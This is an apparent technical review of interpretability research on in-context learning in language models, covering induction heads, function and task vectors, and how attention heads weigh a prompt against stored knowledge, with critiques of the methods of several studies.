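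The model became much worse at copying. After 5,000 training steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one that had ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, while 12 did in the ordinary model.

Its token-loss difference also worsened during training instead of improving suddenly. But when the researchers measured the difference only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement either. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore mostly in copying.

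### When the answer is not in the prompt

Given "small, smaller; big,", a model should continue with "bigger", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Literal induction instead promotes "smaller", because the current token is a comma and "smaller" followed the earlier comma.

Şahin and colleagues call tasks like this abstractive. They compared their two models on 34 of them, with five examples each. The model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. If models had to develop strong copying before they could learn such tasks, the model with suppressed copying should have scored far lower.

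Many of the tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples with the right answer, the ordinary model's score fell to 15.1%, while the other model's rose to 22.1%. The ordinary model had evidently gotten some answers right by copying them from the prompt.

Both models were weak, scoring 4.3% and 6.1% on translation, and the main comparison used one training run for each. A larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The experiment is good evidence that abstractive learning can develop without induction heads appearing abruptly, but an ordinary model may still use those heads once it has them.

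Olsson and colleagues had anticipated such tasks with the idea of approximate matching. If $B^*$ followed $A^*$ earlier in the text and the current token $A$ resembles $A^*$, an induction head might promote a token $B$ that resembles $B^*$. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the test for literal induction but also did something like this. One attended to the corresponding word in another language while the model translated. In a made-up labelling task, another gave about 65% of its attention to labels of the correct category.

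The approximate rule describes the right outcome for "big" but does not explain it. Because "small" resembles "big", a head could find the earlier pair and attend to "smaller". But the token that most resembles "smaller" is "smaller" itself, so resemblance alone does not produce "bigger". The model has to apply the relation between "small" and "smaller" to "big".

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have two kinds of induction head, one that copies tokens and another that copies the meanings of whole words. They looked for the second kind in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing).

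Their test prompt contains random tokens followed by such a word, then repeats the random tokens and the word's first token. In a corrupted copy, different tokens replace everything in the first half. The researchers take a head's output at the last random token, just before the word begins again, and patch it into the corrupted prompt. The head's concept-copying score is the average increase this causes in the probability of the word's *second* token:

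$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big[P(c_2\mid\text{patched}) - P(c_2\mid\text{corrupted})\big],$$

where $C$ is the set of test words. A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" at this point. One that also makes "ax" more likely probably carries information about the whole word.

The highest-scoring heads tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models usually gather its meaning. Few of them were also among the best at copying random tokens.

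Ablation clearly separated concept heads from token heads in Llama-2-7B. The model saw a list of ten words and had to write a second list of their translations, synonyms or antonyms. Ablating the concept heads lowered accuracy on all three tasks but left literal copying intact. Ablating the token heads ruined the model's copying of random tokens but not its performance on the three tasks. Either kind of head was enough to copy ordinary English words. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

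Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop in an equivalent but more compact form. Both models kept the meaning but not the exact tokens, as the two-route account predicts.

In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then tended to output the Chinese translation of the Spanish word, so the patch had changed which concept the model expressed but not the language it used.

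Feucht and colleagues did not test comparatives, but their results suggest how a model might split the task between components. Concept heads could copy the meaning of "big" to the end of the prompt, just as they copy the meaning of a word to translate. Other components would still have to use "small, smaller" to determine that the answer should be a comparative, much as something other than the concept heads kept the translated word in Chinese.

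## In-context learning by representing the task

Tasks such as forming comparatives require more than copying. In 2023, two teams independently found that models represent the demonstrated task as a vector near the end of the prompt. When they inserted this vector into a different prompt, the model often performed the task there too.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They compared ordinary few-shot prompts with copies whose answers they had shuffled. For antonyms, an ordinary prompt might be "hot: cold, up: down, big:" and a shuffled one "hot: down, up: cold, big:", which no longer demonstrates the task.

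Let $a(p)$ be a head's output at the last position of prompt $p$. The researchers first average this output over $N$ ordinary prompts for the same task:

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(p_i).$$

They then run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace the head's output with $\bar a$, and measure how much more probable the right answer $y$ becomes:

$$s(\tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

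Suppose the model gives "small" a probability of 4% on the shuffled prompt and 19% after the replacement, a gain of 0.15. If the same replacement raises "dry" from 10% to 15% on a prompt that ends in "wet:", the gain is 0.05, and the head's average over the two prompts is 0.10. The head's function-vector score is this average taken over many prompts and tasks. The averaged output comes from prompts with many different final words, so it can contain little information specific to "big". If it makes "small" more probable, it probably carries information about the task.

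The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples.

The team added each function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. In GPT-J, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% for shuffled prompts and from 5.5% to 57.5% for prompts without examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests included only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector recovers.

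The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that later components must use it to compute the answer.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the task vector from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. For example, they gave the model "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The model should answer "Yellow", even though its prompt no longer contains the examples. Using "Plum" as a dummy question ensures that the saved vector contains nothing about corn.

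Across 18 tasks and several models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without examples or the vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. In another test, the examples showed one task while the inserted vector represented another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task that put them into the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the vector mostly determined the output.

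### What the vector contains

A function vector could work only by promoting a class of likely answers. Applying the logit lens to the country-capital vector gives tokens such as "Moscow", "Paris" and "London". To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that promoted the original vectors' top 100 tokens to the same degree. For capitals, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy without examples, compared with 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Promoting capital cities may therefore account for much of the country-capital vector's effect, but the antonym vector must do more than promote likely answers.

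Adding and subtracting these vectors sometimes produces a vector for a new task. To make one for naming the capital of the last country in a list, the team added the vectors for copying the last item and naming the first country's capital, then subtracted the one for copying the first item. GPT-J scored 60% with this vector, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. The same method failed for naming the antonym of the last word, where GPT-J scored 7% with the vector and 25% with examples.

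Few-shot learning may itself have separable parts. In 2023, Pan and colleagues distinguished between recognising which labels are possible and learning which inputs go with each label. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two to different attention heads.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It steered each model with a vector, the difference between the model's average residual-stream vectors with and without examples. Accuracy with steering was 82% to 98% for past tenses but only 3% to 39% for reversing a word. It was generally higher on tasks that the model already did better without steering, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf infers that the vectors redirect existing abilities and do not add new ones.

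In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the logit lens seldom found the right answer in any layer of the unmodified run. In five of these, a more flexible probe could find the answer. Nadaf concludes that the vectors act as instructions rather than answers. However, all his prompts named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors did not have to supply it on their own. He also reported the best accuracy among the many layers and vector strengths he tried.

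### How the vector forms and how the model uses it

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how a model builds the vector from its examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026). They let the last position of the prompt attend to only the question and one example at a time, which gave a separate function vector for each example. In Gemma 2 2B, weighted sums of these vectors closely matched the full prompt's vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sums into prompts without examples also reproduced most of the effect of the full prompt's vector.

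The examples do not contribute equally. If the task is to capitalise words, "apple: Apple" shows it clearly, while "Paris: Paris" could also be an example of copying. On prompts with both kinds of example, the function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave the ambiguous examples attention keys taken from unambiguous ones. It grew when the examples could attend to each other, so earlier examples seem to help the model identify which later ones are informative.

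After a function vector supplies the task, other heads have to apply it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B on simple patterns in which the third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Inserting a function vector raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. When the researchers also ablated nine heads that retrieve the item to repeat, accuracy fell to 13% and 29%. They multiplied the vector by 25, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it contributes in a normal run.

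### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 tasks to calculate function-vector scores and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy with ten examples, so they did not evaluate heads on the tasks used to select them.

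In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both function-vector score and induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than the induction heads. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the top heads of each kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

This correlation makes ablation results harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher ablates the 50 heads with the highest induction scores and accuracy falls. If five of them are also strong function-vector heads, those five could have caused the whole drop. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion. When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function-vector score and took the next one instead. They did the reverse when ablating function-vector heads. In Llama 2 7B, which has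 1,024 heads, this excludes about 20 heads from each ablation.

Without exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, but less than ablating function-vector heads. With exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop. Ablating induction heads and ablating function-vector heads had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

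The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from their using the token-loss difference as their measure.

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy and found that ablating induction heads had large effects on it. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some of those heads also worked as function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova's attention-blocking test does not rule this out, because it stopped heads from attending to the labels in the examples, which is also where function-vector heads get their information.

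The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because a function-vector score measures how much a head helps to produce the right few-shot answer, while an induction score measures only where the head attends. Heads chosen by the first score are therefore likely to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The function-vector heads that remain after exclusion can also have fairly high induction scores, so matching may still play some part in how they work. The evidence that larger models can manage these tasks without most pure induction heads is stronger than the evidence that the remaining heads use an entirely different mechanism.

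### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

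Yin and Steinhardt offer two speculative explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, these heads may take on other functions alongside induction, which lowers their induction scores. They prefer the first explanation, because ablating function-vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of damage. But this explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

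Neither explanation requires a model to learn induction first. Şahin and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against such a requirement, because their model with suppressed copying learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt about as well as an ordinary model did. To test the idea directly, they would need to measure function-vector scores in that model. Function-vector heads cannot explain how few-shot learning begins in Pythia, because accuracy started to rise when induction heads appeared, long before step 16,000.

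### Writers and cancellers

Some heads that respond to the demonstrated task do not favour the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule here is to answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the next label should be A. The study used two sets of rules. Rules in the first set compare the numbers with each other or with a threshold, while rules in the second depend on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

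Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, and other heads with large direct effects. Wang then changed the rule shown by the examples, kept the final pair of numbers the same, and measured each head's direct effect as a share of the total change in the model's preference between A and B. Heads that moved this preference towards the right answer by at least 5% of the total change are "writers", and heads that moved it away by at least 5% are "cancellers".

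The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 new prompts when Wang set the outputs of each group to zero.

| Rules and model | Intact | Without cancellers | Without writers | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| Comparison, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 64.0 |
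| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 31.2 | 38.6 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 55.6 | 50.4 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Because the two groups have opposing effects, removing both together can hide what each does. Wang measured the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For the 410-million-parameter model on comparison rules, removing the writers lowered this difference by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both changed it by 0.00 on average. A researcher who ablated all 14 heads together could wrongly conclude that they contribute nothing. A small effect from ablating a group of induction heads could be misleading for the same reason, though Wang did not test this.

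The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. If Wang sampled the numbers and rules evenly, one label is right for about 61% of comparison prompts and 71% of divisibility prompts. A model that always gave the more common label would do at least as well as every intact model in the table. A model that always gave the rarer label would score about 39% and 29%, close to the 41.6% and 31.2% that the 1-billion-parameter model scored without its writers. So the ablations may partly change which label the model prefers rather than how well it follows the rule. Replacing the writers' outputs with their averages even raised accuracy on all three divisibility tests, by 4.0 to 8.8 points.

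Wang found that the cancellers use the content of the prompt. In each of the six tests, Wang shuffled the information that the strongest canceller collected from different positions, but kept its attention weights the same. This removed 52% to 83% of the canceller's direct opposition to the right answer. A head's role also depends on the task. In the smallest model, the cancellers for comparison rules helped the model produce antonyms, but opposed the right answer when it named capital cities.

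It is unclear how far the division applies to function vectors as Todd and colleagues define them. Their method selects the heads with the largest positive average effect, so it should leave out heads that mostly make the right answer less likely. Wang notes that nobody has yet compared the two selection methods under the same conditions.

### Other architectures and other tasks

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how developers build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared three models that each apply 36 layers and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer. The "grown" model started with four layers and gained the rest during training through repeated duplication of layers from its middle. The "looped" model ran the same block of eight layers twice, so it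 had 28 different layers.

The researchers repeated the ablations with exclusion. In all three models, few-shot performance still depended more on function-vector heads, and the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. But when they ablated larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the ordinary one did, which means they rely more on induction. Duplication helps explain this for the grown model, where ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

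Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including Mamba and Mamba2, which replace attention with a running state that they update at each token. Adding function vectors improved Mamba's performance on prompts without examples but hardly affected Mamba2's. In two hybrid models, most of the effect came from the attention layers. Mamba2 may represent tasks in another way, or it may spread the information over so many small heads that no single head carries much.

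The type of task also mattered. Function vectors reliably helped with 17 tasks that draw on what the model learned in training, such as naming capitals or giving antonyms. The gains were smaller and less consistent on 16 tasks that required understanding a supplied text, such as detecting hate speech, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B the vectors reduced performance on these tasks. The most important heads mostly differed between the two types. Earlier work on function vectors concentrated on the first type, so its results may not apply to few-shot learning in general.

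### Gradient descent and Bayesian inference

Other researchers explain in-context learning as a known learning procedure, without starting from particular heads. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) compares it to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights during training. If a linear model starts with weights of zero, one step of gradient descent on examples $(x_i, y_i)$ predicts $\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$ for a new input $x$, where $\eta$ is the step size. An attention head without a softmax can compute the same sum by weighting each answer $y_i$ by how well $x_i$ matches $x$. But the 2022 paper's main experiments, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) describes them, used transformers trained on random linear regression problems, so they are weak evidence about how a language model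 learns to give antonyms. Xie, Liang and colleagues argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. In this account, $P(y\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_t P(y\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid\text{examples})$, where $t$ runs over the possible tasks. This describes what the model computes but not how, so it can be compatible with a circuit account. For example, a function vector could represent the probabilities of the tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found roughly this for tasks seen in training, where the model mixed its learned task vectors in approximately the proportions that Bayes' rule predicts. The gradient-descent account makes a more specific claim about the computation, so it could conflict with a circuit account if the heads select a task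 the model already knows instead of fitting a new rule to the examples. The Bayesian account can also fail as a description of behaviour. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian learner's predictions not drift on average as it adds examples sampled from those predictions.

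## How the prompt and stored knowledge combine and compete

Few-shot tasks such as naming capitals require a model to combine what the examples show with facts it already stores. Yao and colleagues studied this using questions that a model answered wrongly without a demonstration (a worked example placed before the question) but correctly with one. They compared the model's knowledge circuits in the two cases. They propose that in-context learning is an altered use of recall. If so, the demonstration should add something to the recall circuit while the rest of the circuit keeps working.

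### New heads after a demonstration

Their example demonstration is "The comparative form of small is smaller". With this sentence in the prompt, the circuit contained several attention heads that were not in the circuit for the question alone, and these heads attended mainly to the demonstration. The researchers then ablated the new heads on five kinds of question and, for comparison, randomly selected heads. The scores appear to be probabilities of the right answer, in percent.

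| Kind of question | Intact model | Without the new heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 62.24 | 32.55 | 58.18 |
| Sentiment of a word | 89.02 | 55.50 | 88.61 |
| Solid, liquid or gas | 78.74 | 52.85 | 71.24 |
| Gender linked to an occupation | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |
| Occupation of a person | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |

Ablating the new heads removed between 32% and 48% of the score in every row, while ablating random heads removed at most about 10%. The new heads clearly contribute to the answer, but the search selects edges that support the right answer, so ablating the heads it finds should lower the score. Most random heads matter little for any given question, so they are a weak baseline.

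Ablating the heads of the original recall circuit would have been more informative. If that did as much damage with the demonstration as without it, the model would still be using the original circuit, with other heads added. A sentence about an unrelated topic would also have been a useful control, since some heads might join the circuit whenever the prompt gets longer.

### Are the new heads induction heads?

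Yao and colleagues describe the new heads as induction heads, but this doesn't fit their own example. If the question is "The comparative form of big is", an induction head would promote "smaller" instead of the right answer, "bigger". Ablating such heads should have raised the score on comparatives, but the score nearly halved.

Copying could help with sentiment, states of matter and gender, where the demonstration will sometimes contain the right answer. The demonstration will rarely contain the right occupation for another person, yet the new heads accounted for about a third of the score on that task too. They therefore probably do more than copy answers.

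The paper also likens the new heads to function vectors, which fits the comparatives better. This interpretation would agree with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads. Yao and colleagues did not report induction or function-vector scores for the new heads. Those scores would help test the interpretation, as would applying the logit lens to the heads' outputs to see whether they promote "smaller", "bigger" or comparatives in general.

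A head can also attend like an induction head but write something other than the token it attends to. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models example sums whose answers were all one too high, followed by a sum to complete, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". All six models learned to add one, and did better with more examples. In these tests, the expected answer to the last sum (7 in this case) never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

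The researchers traced this behaviour in Gemma 2 9B with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another. They propose the following steps:

1. At "1+1=", the model prepares the ordinary answer, 2.
2. At the next token, "3", heads that attend to the preceding "=" register that the answer differs from the expected one.
3. At the last "=", later heads attend to the answers in the examples and write "add one" to the residual stream.
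4. Heads in the last two layers help to combine this with the ordinary answer, 6, to give 7.

The second and third steps have the same layout as the induction circuit, but they pass on an operation instead of a token. Ye and colleagues call the heads in the third step "function-induction heads". When they replaced the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from prompts showing ordinary addition, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero. The model gave the ordinary sum every time, so its normal arithmetic was intact.

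That replacement may have added an instruction to do ordinary addition as well as removing the instruction to add one. Another experiment avoids this problem. On prompts like "2=2, 3=", where the answer should be 3, adding the outputs of nine of these heads shifted the model towards 4. Each head supplied part of the operation. One promoted the next number, another suppressed the original number, and a third promoted all larger digits. This is good evidence for the third step. The claim that earlier heads register a mismatch is more speculative, since it relies mostly on where they attend and which later heads they influence.

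Heads of this kind could in principle turn "big" into "bigger". The addition experiment also shows how a prompt can modify, rather than replace, a computation the model has already learned.

### What a demonstration can contribute

A demonstration can supply the answer, identify the task, or help the model retrieve a fact it has stored but failed to express. The prompt about Malaysia's currency, which GPT-2 completed with "Malaysian", can illustrate all three. "Malaysia's currency is the ringgit" supplies the answer. "The official currency of Japan is called the yen" shows that the answer should be the name of a currency, but contains no information about Malaysia. "Malaysian prices are in sen" might help the model retrieve "ringgit", because a sen is a hundredth of a ringgit, even though it neither states the answer nor shows the task.

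Researchers can rule out the first possibility by excluding demonstrations that contain the right answer, as Ye and colleagues did. To separate the other two, they could insert a function vector made from questions about other countries' currencies, which carries the task but nothing specific to Malaysia. If it corrected the answer as often as a demonstration does, identifying the task would be enough. If only sentences about Malaysia helped, the model would more likely be failing to retrieve the fact.

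When a question already names the relation, as in "official currency", a demonstration may add little more than the expected form of the answer.

If a demonstration in the prompt corrected a false answer and also restored the mover head's normal output, that would support Yao and colleagues' account of hallucination. They did not report such a test, so their explanations of hallucination and in-context learning remain largely separate.

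### When the prompt contradicts memory

Other researchers gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The early experiments used small models that are now mainly of historical interest, but they introduced the idea of separate attention heads for context and memory.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts that state a false capital and then ask for the capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The 62,992 prompts paired countries with other countries' capitals. Pythia-1.4B answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and with the real capital 43% of the time. Models gave the real capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also gave it more often.

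For each attention head, the researchers measured how much its output favoured the real capital over the one in the prompt:

$$d = h\cdot(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}),$$

where $h$ is the head's output and each $u$ is the unembedding vector for that city. They selected a "memory head", which consistently favoured the real capital, and an "in-context head", which favoured the one in the prompt. They then multiplied each head's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$. With $\alpha = -0.7$ for the memory head, the model gave the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time and the real capital only 4% of the time.

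A negative factor reverses the head's contribution rather than just removing it. Suppose the logit for "Warsaw" is 1 higher than the logit for "London", and the memory head contributes 1.5 to that difference. Without the head, "London" would lead by 0.5 and be about 1.6 times as likely. At $\alpha = -0.7$, the head contributes −1.05, so "London" leads by 1.55 and is about 4.7 times as likely. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the head normally contributes.

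Making the model rely on memory was also harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that named the real capital only from 43% to 50%. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, and the same intervention failed on a wider set of facts, where the model gave both expected answers less often. The head therefore probably recalls places rather than acting as a general switch between memory and context.

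*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer in 96% of cases. The heads that most favoured the true answer, L10H7 and L11H10, attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than retrieving "Apple".

When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the true answer won in 50% of cases, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. Ablating the two heads in GPT-2 small lowered that model's share from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues note that McDougall and colleagues found in 2023 that these two heads suppress copying. They help the true answer mainly by weakening the false one, so they are not memory heads in the same sense as the one in Pythia-1.4B.

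### How well the early results hold up

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the second study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). They found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts even without the false statement, although the dataset was supposed to contain only facts the model completed correctly. After fixing this, they reproduced the main results for both models.

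But the results depended heavily on the wording. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table shows the effect in GPT-2 small, as shares of all prompts.

| Prompt | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence, two heads strengthened | 45% | 52% | 3% |
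| Question | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question, two heads strengthened | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Rephrasing the sentence as a question made the true answer more likely, about as much as strengthening the heads did. The original prompt evidently encouraged the model to complete a repeated sentence. When the researchers made both changes, the false answer almost disappeared, but in about a third of cases something other than the true answer replaced it. This would be expected if the heads suppress copying but don't retrieve the fact.

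Many of the prompts were also a poor test of memory. More than half were about vehicles, computers or electronics, and in most of these the model had to name the company behind a product whose name began with the company's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", so it could copy the true answer from the prompt. Strengthening the two heads made true answers outnumber false ones in only three subject categories, including the two largest. For many of these prompts, the competition may have been between two tokens to copy rather than between copying and recall.

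The researchers found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening two that favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only about 22%. The relevant information may be spread over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the most important ones.

### Heads for context and heads for memory

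Kahardipraja, Achtiba and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for such heads in chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They supplied a document with each question, as in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. They use "in-context learning" broadly, to include taking an answer from such a document even when the prompt contains no examples of a task.

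They measured each head's contribution with a method that starts from the answer's logit and works backwards through the network, dividing the logit among the components that produced it. In one set of prompts, the document contained a false answer and the model gave it. In the other, there was no document and the model answered correctly from memory. A head's score is the difference between its average contributions in the two settings:

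$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}[R_h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{memory}}[R_h].$$

The 100 heads with the highest scores were labeled in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads, since the latter help retrieve knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

In Llama, ablating 20 of the relevant heads lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, and ablating all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%. Ablating random heads had hardly any effect. The researchers selected the heads using one set of questions, but the heads were also important on another. They are therefore less tied to a particular type of fact than the memory head in Pythia-1.4B.

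But the scoring method cannot show how many heads serve both purposes, because it subtracts one contribution from the other. Suppose one head contributes 0.9 when the answer comes from the document and 0.1 when it comes from memory, for a score of 0.8. Another contributes 0.9 and 0.8, for a score of 0.1. The second head matters in both settings but would probably appear in neither group. The groups also cannot overlap, because they come from opposite ends of a single ranking.

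The researchers further divided the in-context heads by which tokens each head drew on. "Task heads" draw on the question, while "retrieval heads" draw on the answer in the document. To test the retrieval heads, the researchers inserted the title of a poem into a biography and increased the heads' attention to it. Mistral then produced the title 97% of the time, compared with 9% when they did the same to random heads. Retrieval heads can evidently copy whatever they attend to, though the test does not show how their attention is directed to the right passage in ordinary use.

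Parametric heads carried more specific information. The researchers took these heads' outputs from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about another. The model then gave the first person's attribute more often than it did with random heads, by about 30 percentage points on average. In Mistral, the rate rose from 13% to 44%. This suggests that the heads carry facts about a subject, as mover heads do in earlier accounts of recall, but not always enough to determine the answer.

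### Detecting which source the model used

If context and memory involve partly different heads, a model's activations should indicate which source an answer came from. Kahardipraja and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe on the outputs of retrieval heads. They used documents that contradicted the model's memory, so each answer could be traced to one source. The probe distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. The heads' attention also located the answer in the document in 84% to 97% of cases.

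Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided contradictions by making only one source available. They tested whether a model could recall the name of a person, place or thing mentioned in a Wikipedia passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to rely on memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage. This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

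They scored their probes by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two sources. Linear probes that combined information from all layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token the model generated and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68. The wording therefore gave some information about the source, but not enough to explain the probes' performance.

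A probe could also succeed by detecting whether the answer appears anywhere in the prompt, even if the model doesn't use it. To test this, Boer and colleagues took questions the model could already answer and put the answers in unrelated passages. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a small neural network's fell to 0.54. The linear probe therefore detects more than the answer's presence, but seems to rely partly on it.

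This makes another result hard to interpret. When both the passage and the model's memory contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. The researchers conclude that models usually rely on the context rather than memory, but the test has no independent check of which source the model used. Blocking attention to the passage would help, because an answer that depended on the passage should then become less likely.

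### Hallucination with a document in the prompt

A model can ignore a passage that contains the answer, or use an irrelevant passage when it should rely on memory. Boer and colleagues studied both failures with their probe, which indicates whether the model used the passage or its memory. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, errors were up to about 70% more common if the probe indicated that the model had used the passage. When only the passage contained the answer, errors were about 30% more common if the probe indicated memory.

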